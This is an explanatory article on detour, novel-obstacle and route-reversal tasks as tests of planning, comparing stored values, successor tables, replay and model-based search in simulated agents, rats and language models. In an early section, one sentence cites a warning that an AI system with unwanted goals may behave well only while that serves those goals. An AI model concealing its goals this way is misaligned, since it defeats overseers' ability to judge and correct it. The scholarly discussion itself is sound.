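# Detour and route-reversal tasks as evidence of planning in AI agents

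## What planning is and how a blocked or reversed route tests for it

In a detour task, something blocks the usual or direct route to a goal, so the subject has to take a longer one. A route-reversal task exchanges start and goal, or makes the subject travel a known route backwards. Psychologists have set detour problems for animals since the early twentieth century. *The detour paradigm in animal cognition* (Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath, 2017) describes one of the first, in which dogs could see their owner through a window but had to go round by the door. Researchers now give similar problems to artificial agents, including game-playing networks trained by trial and error and language models that read a maze as text. The tasks are meant to show whether the subject plans, by working out where different courses of action would lead and choosing on that basis, or only repeats responses that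 worked before.

A hypothetical maze has two routes from start to goal. One is a corridor that runs four squares east. The other is a loop that runs two squares north, four east and two south, for a total of eight moves. A rat has run the corridor for food every day for weeks, a game-playing network has crossed the same layout thousands of times, and a language model has received the layout as a grid of characters several times and has always moved east. The experimenter then puts a wall in the first square of the corridor, and all three go north and reach the goal by the loop.

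*Solving the detour problem in navigation* (Spiers and Gilbert, 2015) reports that rats that already knew a maze adjusted their path quickly when the psychologists Tolman and Honzik blocked it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and includes levels in which walls appear and disappear. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, walks through text grids one move at a time.

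The same eight moves can come from different processes. The rat may remember the layout from earlier exploration, or it may push at the wall until it gives up and wanders north. The network's training may have included so many walls that going north beside one is a stored response. The language model is given the whole map and may write out the route before it answers.

How far a result generalises depends on whether planning or stored responses produced the agent's moves. If an agent plans well, an observer who knows its goal can predict its route through a maze that nobody has tried. Moves that come from stored responses are predictable only in situations similar to those that formed the responses. Arghal and colleagues argue that attributing a goal to an agent helps to explain and predict what it does, but they warn that behaviour alone is weak evidence for the attribution. An agent may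 pursue a goal and fail for lack of ability, and a system with unwanted goals may behave well for as long as good behaviour serves those goals.

### Stored values and computed consequences

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward. A *state* is the agent's situation, here the square it occupies. An *action* is one of its possible moves. A *transition function* determines the next state from the current state and action. In the grids of Arghal and colleagues, a move takes the agent to the adjacent square unless that square is a wall, in which case the agent stays in place. A *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The *value* of an action is the future reward the agent can expect after taking it, usually with later rewards counting for less.

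Suppose that reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, multiplied by 0.9 for each move after the first. Going east from the start reaches the goal on the fourth move, so "east" has a value of 0.9³, or about 0.73. Going north reaches it on the eighth, so "north" has a value of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48.

An agent under *model-free control* stores such values and picks the action with the highest one. It does not need to know how the squares connect. It learns the values from experience, for instance by this rule:

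Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here Q(s, a) is the stored value of action a in state s, r is the reward just received, γ is the discount of 0.9, s′ is the state in which the agent lands, and α is the learning rate. When a wall blocks the way east, the agent still tries to go east, because "east" has the higher stored value. It hits the wall and stays where it was, with no reward. If α is 0.5, each bump reduces the stored value of "east" by five per cent, so the agent needs nine bumps before "east" falls below "north".

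Under *model-based control*, the agent chooses by computing the consequences of its actions from its knowledge of which state follows which action. After bumping into the wall or seeing it once, the agent can correct the single entry that has changed, recording that east from the start now leads back to the start. It then recomputes and goes north on its next move. Using stored values takes less computation but causes errors once those values are out of date. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* starts from this trade-off to explain why people are flexible in some choices and rigid in others.

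Simulations bear the contrast out, with a complication. De Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, ran both kinds of agent through a maze whose layout kept changing. When a barrier cut the learned route, the model-free agents hung about in the same region and often failed. But the model-based agents also made some poor choices at first, because the model they were searching described the old maze. A wrong turn straight after a change is therefore no proof that an agent does not plan. (The same study tested an intermediate method, the successor representation, which stores how often each state is likely to follow from each other one.)

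### What counts as planning

Bush and colleagues needed a definition of planning that could apply to a network without a built-in world model. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. An agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions.

Each condition excludes a different case. An agent that turns away from walls by reflex has no plan. An agent that replays a memorised sequence of moves has a plan of sorts but has not evaluated it. A network's activations may also contain information about its next ten moves that the network does not use to choose them.

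Older definitions are close to this one. Classical AI treats planning as a search for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal. *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* (Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues, 2011) defines spatial planning as the ability to "mentally evaluate alternative sequences of actions" in order to infer the best path. Bush and colleagues drop the usual requirement in reinforcement learning that the agent consult an explicit world model, and require only that it predict consequences somehow. Under the usual requirement, a network that learned everything by trial and error could never count as planning, whatever it computed internally. Engineers call an agent "model-free" when its design contains no explicit world model, but such an agent might still learn to compute consequences in its activations, and Bush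 and colleagues argue that theirs did.

*Lookahead search* is only one way to plan, so evidence of planning is not necessarily evidence of lookahead search. An agent that uses it works step by step through possible future states and compares alternatives before it acts. The simplest version, tree search, simulates every possible sequence of actions and adds up the value of each. With four actions per square, looking eight moves ahead means simulating 4⁸, or 65,536, sequences, so practical versions use rules of thumb to discard most of them. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* describes another approach, which starts from the desired end state and infers what would bring it about. Spiers and Gilbert raise the possibility that an animal may recall one recent journey whole and follow it, without tree search. If the animal first checks that the recalled route still leads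 to the goal, it has planned with very little search.

The definition also covers only planning at the moment of decision. Some agents use a world model during training to improve their policy or stored values, then act without consulting it. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this background planning. When the corridor is closed, such an agent has the same outdated values as the model-free agent above, unless it gets time to retrain on a corrected model before the test. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, plans at the moment of decision because it runs a search algorithm over a learned model before each move. Its programmers wrote that search, so no detour task is needed to show that it plans. It is harder to tell whether a network plans when no one has built a search procedure into it.

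### Planning inside a network and search on the page

Language models add a difficulty because many of them can search in the reasoning they write before answering. A model can try a corridor in that text, note that it is closed and go back. *Internal planning*, by contrast, takes place in a network's activations, without written steps or an attached search program.

The gap between planning with and without written reasoning can be large. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured it with star-shaped graphs, in which several branches of equal length run out from a centre. The model is given the list of links and the node at the end of one branch, and must name the first node on the path from the centre to that end. All branches look alike from the centre, so the model can beat chance only by following the links between the centre and the target. With its written reasoning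 switched off, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 beat chance on branches up to seven steps long. This count is generous, because a model passed a given length if it beat chance with any one number of branches. Language models trained to write out the search, tracing back from the target, solved graphs of twenty steps after only twenty training updates.

A language model that gets around a wall after writing a page of reasoning has therefore shown that it can search in writing, but perhaps little internal planning. The distinction also matters for oversight, because people can read and check written reasoning. Xu and colleagues argue that if internal planning stays shallow, models will have to write down the reasoning that complex tasks need. They add that the limit may lie in what models can discover when trained only on final answers, since earlier work had taught small networks to carry out at least fifteen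 internal steps by mixing easy problems with hard ones.

Researchers define planning inside a language model in different ways. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines latent planning as having an internal representation that causes the model to produce a particular later word and also shapes the words leading up to it. For example, a model planning to write "accountant" first writes "an" rather than "a". Such a plan guides the model's behaviour, but a model can meet this definition without comparing "accountant" with any alternative.

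### Blocked routes, new obstacles and reversed routes

Detour tasks differ in what the subject can see. Kabadayi and colleagues review a form, used in at least 127 studies, in which the animal sees the goal behind a barrier and has to move away from the goal to reach it. Seeing food tempts the animal to go straight toward it, and many species do better when the barrier is opaque than when an almost identical one is transparent. An animal that fails may therefore know the route but be unable to resist going straight for the food. If the goal drops out of sight once the animal sets off, the animal also has to remember where the goal was.

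A detour off a learned route is a different problem because the goal is often hidden and habit drives the animal forward. According to Spiers and Gilbert, the animal must detect the change, inhibit its current plan and select another course, which may begin by leading away from the goal. To choose well, it must use its memory of the layout. For either kind of detour, the *required detour* is the length of the shortest possible route minus the length it would have with no obstacles. In the maze above, that is eight minus four, or four moves.

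A *novel-obstacle task* changes a setting that the agent already knows by making a barrier appear, move or disappear. If the new barrier blocks the usual route, the task is also a detour task. The change may instead open a shortcut or have no effect on the route. Changes with no effect are a valuable control. In a brain-imaging experiment by Iaria and colleagues, described by Spiers and Gilbert, fences in a virtual environment sometimes moved into the participant's way and sometimes moved to where they did not affect the route. An agent that changes its route in both cases is responding to the fact that something changed, not to how the change affects its route.

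Route-reversal tasks also vary widely. Arghal and colleagues swapped start and goal on a grid that the language model could see in full. The swap keeps the grid's size, wall density and shortest path length the same, so it tests whether performance depends on incidental features of the layout. The model needs no memory of the original journey and can treat the swapped grid as a new maze. An animal retracing a learned route, however, depends on memory. If it stored the route as a chain of places and actions, each link contains the action for the way out but not for the way back. A map of how places connect works in both directions, provided that every passage can be travelled both ways. Even then, the animal can retrace its route without a search by reversing the order of its moves and inverting each one. The loop in the example runs north twice, east four times and south twice, so the way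 back is north twice, west four times and south twice.

In all these tasks, the first decision after the change is the most informative, because the agent has not yet had a chance to learn from new trials. A *first-choice test* scores only that decision. Later successes are ambiguous, because repeated failure weakens the old response until the agent switches to another, as the nine bumps did above. Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, note that scoring only first choices leaves very few informative trials per animal, so they gave mice a new start and a new goal on every trial. They also chose mazes in which the shortest path often leads away from the goal, because otherwise a mouse could make the right first choice by simply heading towards the goal, without using the layout.

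### Probes and interventions

Researchers can examine an artificial network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, as well as its behaviour. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a chosen piece of information from those activations. A linear probe gives each possible answer k a score, w_k · g, where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of weights learned from examples. It then picks the answer with the highest score. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square of the Sokoban board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did. They also trained probes on the raw board for comparison, because a successful probe might be computing the answer from the board instead of reading it from the network.

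A probe can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Researchers can test for use with an *intervention*, in which they change the network's activations or weights and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Bush and colleagues added a probe's weights for answer k to the activations for a chosen square, g′ = g + w_k, which pushes the network towards representing that answer there. In levels with a short path and a long one, they added the weights for "never" along the short path and the weights for the appropriate direction at the first square of the long path. If the agent's route depends on the plan the probes detect, the agent should now take the long path, even though the short one is still open.

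## What stored values, predictive maps and search each predict

We can work out what each mechanism predicts in a small maze. Nine squares form a ring, with the start S and the goal G on opposite sides. The short arm runs S-A-B-F-G and the long arm runs S-C-D-E-H-G. As before, the reward for entering G is 1 and the discount γ is 0.9. The short arm takes four moves, so going from S to A is worth 0.9³, or 0.729. The long arm takes five, so going from S to C is worth 0.9⁴, or 0.656. An agent that has learned the maze therefore goes to A.

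The experimenter then closes the passage between B and F. An agent that still goes to A must come back through S and take the long arm, which takes seven moves in all, so going to A is now worth 0.9⁶, or 0.531. Going to C is still worth 0.656, so it is now the right first move.

Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, tested several kinds of simulated agent in this way, using mazes on a 10-by-10 grid. They ran each of three tasks 500 times per agent. In *latent learning*, the agent explores a maze without rewards and then finds out where a reward is. In the detour task, a wall closes the best route. In *policy revaluation*, which they devised, a large reward appears in a place that the agent's habits lead it away from. After each change, they recorded the values the agent would use to make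 its next choice. Agents capable of solving a task could still fail it if their settings were poor, but the kinds of agent that failed did so with every setting they tried.

### Stored values

The earlier rule for Q(s, a) is a form of temporal-difference learning, which corrects an estimate after every move. The version for V(s), the stored value of a square, computes a prediction error δ and shifts V(s) by a fraction α of that error:

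δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

An agent that has learned action values for the ring stores 1 for moving from F to G, 0.9 for B to F, 0.81 for A to B and 0.729 for S to A.

Each correction changes only the entry for the square the agent has just left. Suppose the experimenter sets the agent down at B, lets it push at the closed passage, lifts it out and repeats this many times. The value of moving on from B falls until turning back to A looks better, at 0.729. The entries at A and S stay the same because the agent has not moved from either square. Back at S, the agent compares 0.729 with 0.656 and wrongly goes to A.

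Walking the route again changes this. Suppose the learning rate α is 1, its maximum. When the agent walks from A to B, the stored value of that move drops from 0.81 to 0.656, because the best move from B is now worth only 0.729. The stored value of moving from S to A has not dropped yet, because the agent updated it on reaching A, before it went on to B. If the experimenter returns the agent to S, it goes to A a second time, and the value of that move falls to 0.9 × 0.656, or 0.590. This is below the 0.656 for C, so the agent takes the long arm on its third try.

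The experimenter therefore has to keep the agent near the block while it learns that the path is blocked, and then score its first choice from S. To do this, Russek and colleagues had each agent take 40 single steps from the square beside the new wall. They point out that in several animal studies the subject set off from the usual start and met the barrier on the way, which gave it a chance to relearn the values along the route. Human participants in *The detour problem in a stochastic environment* (Fakhari, Khodadadi and Busemeyer, 2017) likewise discovered a blocked path only by walking along it.

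Machine-learning researchers have built the condition into a benchmark. In *The LoCA Regret*, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) trained agents in a world with two goals, worth 4 and 2, and then cut the first reward to 1. A one-way passage kept each agent close to the devalued goal while it learned of the change. An agent that recomputed its values from a learned model then headed for the other goal at once, even if it had learned the model slowly, while agents with stored values needed more training. Whether an agent needs any retraining is better evidence about planning than how much it needs, because many techniques with no special link to world models also shorten retraining, as *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) notes.

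### A table of future visits

An agent can also use temporal-difference learning to predict where it will be, as Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed. The resulting table is the successor representation. Its entry for squares s and s′ is the number of future visits to s′ that the agent can expect when it starts from s and follows policy π, with later visits counting less:

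M(s, s′) = E[ Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ₊₁ = s′) | s₀ = s ]

The sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and 1(·) equals 1 if the agent is at s′ at that moment and 0 otherwise. This version, from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), starts counting at the next square, which suits a reward for entering the goal. Russek and colleagues also count the agent's current square, which shifts the discounts by one step but doesn't change any of the choices in the ring.

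To get values, the agent multiplies the table by a list w of the rewards for entering each square:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) w(s′), or V = Mw

For an agent that always walks each arm to its end, the row for A contains 1 for B, 0.9 for F and 0.81 for G. The only reward is at G, so A has a value of 0.81, and going there from S is worth 0.9 × 0.81, or 0.729 as before. This takes one multiplication and no simulated steps when the agent chooses, but the map must store n² entries for a maze of n squares.

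Because the agent stores places and rewards separately, it can use a newly found reward without relearning the map. If it wanders round the ring without reward, turning either way with equal chance, and is then placed at G, where it finds a reward, only w changes. The next multiplication gives 0.715 for going to A and 0.585 for going to C, so the agent takes the shorter arm on its first trial. These figures differ from 0.729 and 0.656 because the table describes aimless wandering. An agent with stored values has learned only that G is good and must still discover how to get there.

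In the latent-learning simulations of Russek and colleagues, the successor agent's values pointed along the shortest path after 25,000 steps of exploration and 20 single steps at the rewarded square. The agent with stored values learned nothing about the route, even though it could look one step ahead. Success with a moved or newly discovered reward is therefore poor evidence of search.

The detour task is harder for this agent. It updates the table with the same kind of rule as before, applied to a whole row:

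M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + α [ 1ₛ′ + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·) ]

Here 1ₛ′ is a row with a 1 for the square just entered and zeros elsewhere. Pushing at the closed passage shrinks the entry for G in B's row towards zero, but A's row still contains 0.81 for G. Going to A is therefore still worth 0.729, and the agent makes the same mistake as the agent with stored values. In the simulated detour, too, the successor agent's values led it towards the barrier. The review *Predictive representations* (2024) describes the table as a compilation of the one-step transitions. The comparison with software fits because a changed line of source code has no effect until someone recompiles the program.

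The failure comes from this way of updating the table, and there are others. *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) simulated an agent that treats the entries as uncertain, correlated estimates, so evidence about one row can shift others. The agent partly adapted to changed transitions without replaying any experience, and the people whose choices it was meant to explain also partly adapted. In the ring, such an agent could lower its estimate for A after visiting only B. A stored table could therefore produce a partial preference for the detour, so researchers who rule out the table because the first choice was correct need to say which version they are ruling out.

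### Recomputing the table before each choice

The agent can avoid stale rows by storing single steps and rebuilding the table whenever it has to choose. Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Averaging over the actions that the policy would take gives a one-step table T:

T(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

Adding up the squares the agent could reach in one step, two steps, three steps and so on gives the successor table:

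M = T + γT² + γ²T³ + …

After the block, the agent corrects one row of T to remove the passage from B to F. When the agent then recomputes M, every row that depended on the passage changes. In simulations by Russek and colleagues, an agent of this kind passed both the latent learning task and the detour task.

It still falls short of full planning, because T contains the agent's old policy. In the ring, that policy is to go from A to B. The only open passage at B now leads back to A, so the rebuilt table predicts that the agent will move back and forth between A and B forever. The table therefore gives going to A a value of 0 instead of the true 0.531. Both figures are below the 0.656 for going to C, so the agent chooses C and passes the test, and its choice alone doesn't reveal the mistake.

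Policy revaluation shows how a predictive map depends on the agent's old policy. In this test, the ring has an added dead-end room, X, reached from D. The agent looked into X while exploring but has since always gone from D to E. The experimenter puts a reward of 10 in X, places the agent there to find it, then returns the agent to S. The best plan is now S-C-D-X, worth 10 × 0.9², or 8.1. But the agent's policy at D is still to go to E, so its table predicts no visits to X from C, and the new reward doesn't change the value of C. The agent compares the old values, 0.729 for A and 0.656 for C, and goes to A.

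Russek and colleagues based their version on the latent-learning maze. The agent made 20 trips to one reward, alternating between two starting places, and then learned of a reward twice as large elsewhere. Both successor agents, the one with a stored table and the one that rebuilt it, kept heading for the smaller reward from one of the starting places. Standard model-based control solves the task because it computes the best action at each later square, regardless of what the agent used to do there.

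Even this does not make policy revaluation a pure test of search, since a different stored table can pass it. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* proposes a "default representation", which records long-run closeness between places under a fixed default policy, such as moving at random. The agent pays a small penalty for departing from the default, and in return can compute its best values v* in a single pass:

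exp(v*) = M P exp(r)

In this equation, M is the default representation, P holds the probabilities of reaching each possible goal from the other squares, and r lists the rewards at those goals. M does not depend on the current goal, so in the ring the agent would account for the reward in X without relearning anything. On a decision tree seven levels deep, the method came close to the optimal average cost. But a new barrier changes which places are close to each other, so the agent has to revise M.

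### Replay between choices

Another kind of agent also stores values, but updates them from both real and simulated experience. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes a family of algorithms that do this, called Dyna. The agent first decides whether the next step will be real or hypothetical. In a real step, it acts, observes the next state and the reward, and updates its model of the world. In a hypothetical step, it picks a state and an action and takes the result from the model. It then applies the same correction to its stored values in both cases. Dyna-Q, the version for action values, uses the ordinary rule for Q(s, a).

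Two hypothetical moves are enough to solve the detour in the ring if they come in the right order and α is 1. After learning about the block at B, the agent replays the move from A to B, whose value drops to 0.656, and then the move from S to A, whose value drops to 0.590. When the experimenter places the agent at S, it goes to C on its first real attempt. The agent with stored values made the same two corrections by walking. In the reverse order, the two replays would leave the value of going from S to A unchanged, and an agent that picks moves at random needs many draws before it replays the useful ones in the right order. With enough draws, the value of going from S to A settles at 0.531.

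Russek and colleagues gave Dyna-Q either 10 or 10,000 replayed moves after each change, favoring recent memories. It passed all three tasks with 10,000 and failed all three with 10. They also built a hybrid, SR-Dyna, which uses replay to update a successor table whose entries are pairs of squares and actions. These updates use the best action under the current rewards, whatever action the agent took at the time, so the table doesn't depend on the old policy. SR-Dyna also passed all three tasks with 10,000 replayed moves. With 10, it still passed latent learning, because a new reward requires no change to the table, but it failed the other two.

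A correct first choice after a rest may therefore come from work the agent finished before the choice began. Sutton calls this planning and describes it as a series of shallow searches, usually one move deep, that together reach the same result as a deep search. But it is background planning, because at S the agent only reads two stored numbers. To distinguish this from search at the moment of choice, Russek and colleagues suggest varying the time available. Shortening the rest or filling it with a distracting task should hurt an agent that relies on replay, while time pressure during the choice should hurt an agent that searches.

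### Search over a model

For full model-based control in a maze where every action has a certain result, the best value of a square is

V*(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γV*(s′) ]

where s′ is the square to which a leads. Because V* appears on both sides, the agent has to solve the equation for many squares together. It can use tree search, or it can use value iteration, which applies the equation to every square again and again until the numbers stop changing. After the block, either method finds that the best continuation from A leads back through S, and values going to A at 0.531. The agent goes to C. Only tree search is lookahead search in the strict sense, and the first choice does not reveal which method produced it.

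An agent with a correct model can still fail the test because its search is shallow, so a failure does not show that it has no model. Suppose the agent has the block in its model but looks only one move ahead and relies on stored values beyond that. At S it looks at A, finds the old value of 0.81, and makes the wrong move. van Seijen and colleagues tested a comparable agent, which learned a model but recomputed only the value of its current state at each step. After the local change it needed some retraining, though far less than agents without a model.

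An agent in the ring needs to look only two moves ahead to choose correctly. Its search reaches B, and its stored value for B is up to date because it has pushed at the passage there. It values going to A at 0.9² × 0.729, or 0.590, and chooses C. How deep the search must go depends on the distance between the choice and the nearest square whose stored value the agent has already corrected. To get evidence of deep search, an experimenter has to put the block far from the start and keep the agent from correcting any values in between.

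### A rule from layouts to moves

All the agents so far learn about one maze. A network that trains on thousands of mazes can learn something else, a fixed function that takes the layout, the current square and the goal as input and returns a move:

a = f(layout, s, g)

Training adjusts f until its moves are good, and at test the network only applies f. For the ring, f could be a lookup table. The ring has nine passages, each open or closed, which makes 2⁹, or 512, layouts. A table with one first move for each layout handles every block on the trip from S to G, and another 512 entries handle the trip from G to S. An agent with this table makes the right first choice after any change without forming a sequence of actions or comparing alternatives.

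Larger mazes have too many layouts for a lookup table. A 10-by-10 grid in which any square may be a wall has 2¹⁰⁰ possible layouts, or about 10³⁰. A network trained on such grids must learn something more compact, but that need not be search. The rule "take the shorter arm unless it is blocked" solves every ring with two arms, whatever their lengths and wherever the block is. A network that had learned this rule would pass a first-choice test in a ring it had never seen, but it would fail in a maze with three arms, two of them blocked.

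The learned rule works only if the block is in the agent's input. An agent that sees the whole maze, such as a network looking at a game board or a language model reading a text grid, receives the changed layout directly. Keeping an agent away from the rest of the maze while it learns of the block reveals whether it relies on stored values or successor tables, but that precaution is impossible or irrelevant when the agent sees the whole maze. An agent that has met the block only at B would have to add it to an internal map before the rule could use it. The learned rule is therefore a more serious alternative explanation to search in the tests that are easiest to give to language models and game-playing networks.

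*Neural sampling from cognitive maps enables goal-directed imagination and planning* describes a simple relative of such a rule in a model of navigation in open space. The model takes the difference between the neural codes for the goal and for the current place, and a learned matrix turns that difference directly into a movement towards the goal. The model can also use this matrix to plan. It predicts where the movement would lead, feeds that place back in and repeats the process to produce an imagined route, and adding noise produces several different routes. A direct rule and a planner can therefore share most of their parts, so finding the rule inside a network would not show whether the network also uses it to plan routes. A sufficiently general f might even search in its own intermediate steps, and it would then no longer differ from a planner.

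### Exchanging start and goal

In the route-reversal task, all the passages are open, the agent starts at G and the reward is at S. The stored values are useless because they all lead towards G. Whether the successor table helps depends on how the agent learned it. If the agent only walked from S to G, and the experimenter carried it back each time, no row contains a future visit to S. The entries for S in the rows for F and H are then both zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer either arm.

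If the agent learned the table by wandering in both directions, the new reward at S changes only w. Going to F is then worth 0.715 and going to H 0.585, the same values as in latent learning, because the ring is symmetric. The agent takes the short arm home on its first attempt, without search. An agent with a stored table can therefore pass a route-reversal task after two-way exploration, because the task only moves the reward.

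A table can even acquire the way back from one-way trips, if the learning rule ignores the order of events. Keck, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of symmetry in local learning rules on predictive neural representations*, studied a rule of this kind, which may resemble learning in part of the hippocampus. The resulting table describes an average of the observed transitions and the same transitions run backwards:

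P = ½ (P_forward + P_backward)

In the ring, an agent using this rule would predict visits to S from F even if it had never walked that way. Keck and colleagues trained simulated agents to reach one target for 400 episodes, then moved the target and let them relearn only the rewards. On average, the agents with the symmetric rule found the new targets in fewer steps than those with the ordinary rule, though their results varied widely. They also did better in a maze of several chambers with some paths closed, though both kinds of agent did worse there than in the simpler mazes. Agents with the ordinary rule did better on a graph with one-way links, because many of the return trips that the symmetric rule predicts are impossible there.

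Other details of exploration matter too. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, let simulated agents explore a maze, in some runs with one-way doors. Exploring with the doors gave the successor agent a table weighted towards the squares ahead. Once the doors were removed, it learned to reach the goal within a limit of 500 steps, which it could not do after exploring without them. A Dyna agent did not benefit from exploring with the doors. By the ring calculation, a table weighted forward in this way would hinder the agent on the trip back.

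If its model includes the moves in the homeward direction, a searching agent values going to F at 0.729 and going to H at 0.656, so it takes the short arm home. An agent that can plan may therefore fail the reversal only because its model lacks those moves, and an agent that succeeds may be using a table instead of searching.

In the table of outcomes, "passes" means the first choice after the change is correct. The results for stored values, successor tables, replay and search on the first three tasks follow the simulations and analysis of Russek and colleagues. The remaining entries follow from the ring.

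| Mechanism | Latent learning: a reward appears in a known maze | Detour: the agent meets the block only locally | Policy revaluation: a larger reward appears off the practised route | Reversal: start and goal change places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Stored successor table | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes after two-way exploration, fails after one-way trips |
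| Successor table recomputed from single steps | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes if the recorded policy includes moves both ways |
| Stored values with ample replay (Dyna-Q) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes if the replayed moves include the way back |
| Stored values with little replay | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Successor table with ample replay (SR-Dyna) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes if the replayed moves include the way back |
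| Successor table with little replay | Passes | Fails | Fails | As for the stored successor table |
| Full model-based search | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes if the model includes the way back |
| Learned rule from layout to move | Passes if the input shows the reward | Passes if the input shows the block | Passes if the input shows both rewards and training covered such choices | Passes if training covered such trips |

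## Blocked routes and shortcuts in rats and people

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik gave rats a harder problem than the ring. Their maze had three paths from a choice point to food. Path 1, the shortest, ran straight ahead. Path 2 curved out to one side and rejoined path 1 partway along, so the two shared their final stretch. Path 3, the longest, curved out to the other side and reached the food without using that stretch. With training, the rats came to prefer path 1 to path 2 and path 2 to path 3.

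Tolman and Honzik blocked the maze at one of two points. The first was on path 1, before the junction with path 2. A rat that ran into this block came back and usually took path 2, the shortest path still open. The second point was on the shared stretch beyond the junction, so a block there closed path 2 as well. After running along path 1 and meeting this block, most rats came back to the choice point and took path 3, although path 2 was their usual second choice. Tolman and Honzik attributed this to "insight", a grasp of the problem that does not depend on trial and error. Dewsbury (2000), in *Comparative cognition in the 1930s*, quotes their claim that the experiment had "definitely proved" insight.

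The second block is a good test because an agent that relies on stored values chooses the wrong path. Suppose the three paths take four, six and nine moves. With a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.9, the first step onto path 1 is worth 0.729, onto path 2 0.590 and onto path 3 0.430. Running into the block lowers the values along path 1, but the agent hasn't walked along path 2, so the value of that path stays at 0.590 and the agent takes it. An agent with a successor table makes the same mistake if it updates only the rows for squares it visits, since the rows for path 2 still predict a visit to the food. In the ring, an agent that met the block on an ordinary run could relearn the values on its way, but that doesn't help here because the rat must choose between two paths it has not just used.

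Taking path 3 is therefore evidence that the rat connected the block with path 2, but not of how it did so. Martinet and colleagues simulated a rat that solves this task with a signal spreading outwards from the food. The signal passes between neighbouring places in a learned map and weakens at each link, so the strongest signal to reach the rat arrives by the shortest open route. This search runs from the goal back to the rat, and the simulated rat never imagines one route and then another. Replaying remembered moves during the walk back to the choice point could also correct the value of path 2 before the rat chooses again.

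Other psychologists doubted that the rats had made the connection. One of Tolman's students, Hsiao, had reported similar evidence of insight in 1929, but Dewsbury lists three later papers that questioned whether insight was needed to explain such results, by Gilhousen in 1931, Keller and Hill in 1936 and Kuo in 1937. Kuo, who had also studied under Tolman, called words such as "insight" and "reasoning" "lazy substitutes for a more careful laboratory analysis". His title, *Forced movement or insight?*, suggests that the layout of the maze and the rat's movement might determine which way it turns. Paths 2 and 3 leave on opposite sides, so a rat will appear to understand the maze if a long retreat from the far block makes it swing one way and a short retreat from the near block makes it swing the other.

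A better-controlled version would put one block just before the junction and the other just after it. The rats would then retreat almost the same distance from either block, but the correct choice would switch from path 2 to path 3. Swapping the sides of the two paths for half the rats would control for any general preference for left or right.

### The sunburst maze

Tolman's group later tested whether rats could pick out a path they had never walked. In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut* (1946), Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish trained 56 rats to cross a round table, go through a walled alley and follow a narrow path that turned left, then right, then right again towards the food. Each rat made only five full runs. The experimenters then blocked the alley, removed the rest of the old route and attached 18 new paths radiating from the edge of the table. Twelve of these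 were six feet long and ten degrees apart. The other six were shorter because the room was too small.

Path 6 ended four inches from the former entrance to the food box. Three rats chose no path within six minutes. Of the other 53 rats, 19 (36 per cent) ran to the end of path 6. An even spread over the twelve long paths would have put four or five rats on each. Only nine per cent took either of the two paths closest to the old route. Tolman and colleagues concluded that the rats had learned where the food was, not just a series of turns. In 1948 Tolman introduced the term "cognitive map" for this kind of knowledge, and the sunburst maze became some of the best-known evidence for it.

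The 36 per cent had explored before they chose a path, so theirs were not strictly first choices. No rat settled on a path in under 85 seconds, and the average was almost three and a half minutes. Before choosing, the rats went back into the blocked alley, walked round the table and ran a foot or so out along several paths before returning. They got no food on these trips, so they could not have learned from reward which path to choose, but they had plenty of time to look around.

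The rats also had a visual cue, a five-watt bulb six inches behind the food box. It was the only light in the room and stayed there during the test, so a rat could have reached the right area by running towards it. Tolman and colleagues replied that the rats had faced the light head-on in training, whereas on path 6 it was 50 degrees to one side. If the rats were ignoring that difference, they should have chosen paths 5 and 7, where the angles were 40 and 60 degrees, nearly as often. Only five rats took either path.

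But this reply also raises a problem for the map explanation. Paths 5 and 7 led close to the food too, and all the paths looked alike. According to Kim (2022), in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, Gentry, Brown and Kaplan argued in 1947 that rats choosing by a map should therefore have clustered around path 6. Either the rats could tell apart directions that differed by ten degrees, or the peak at path 6 was partly luck.

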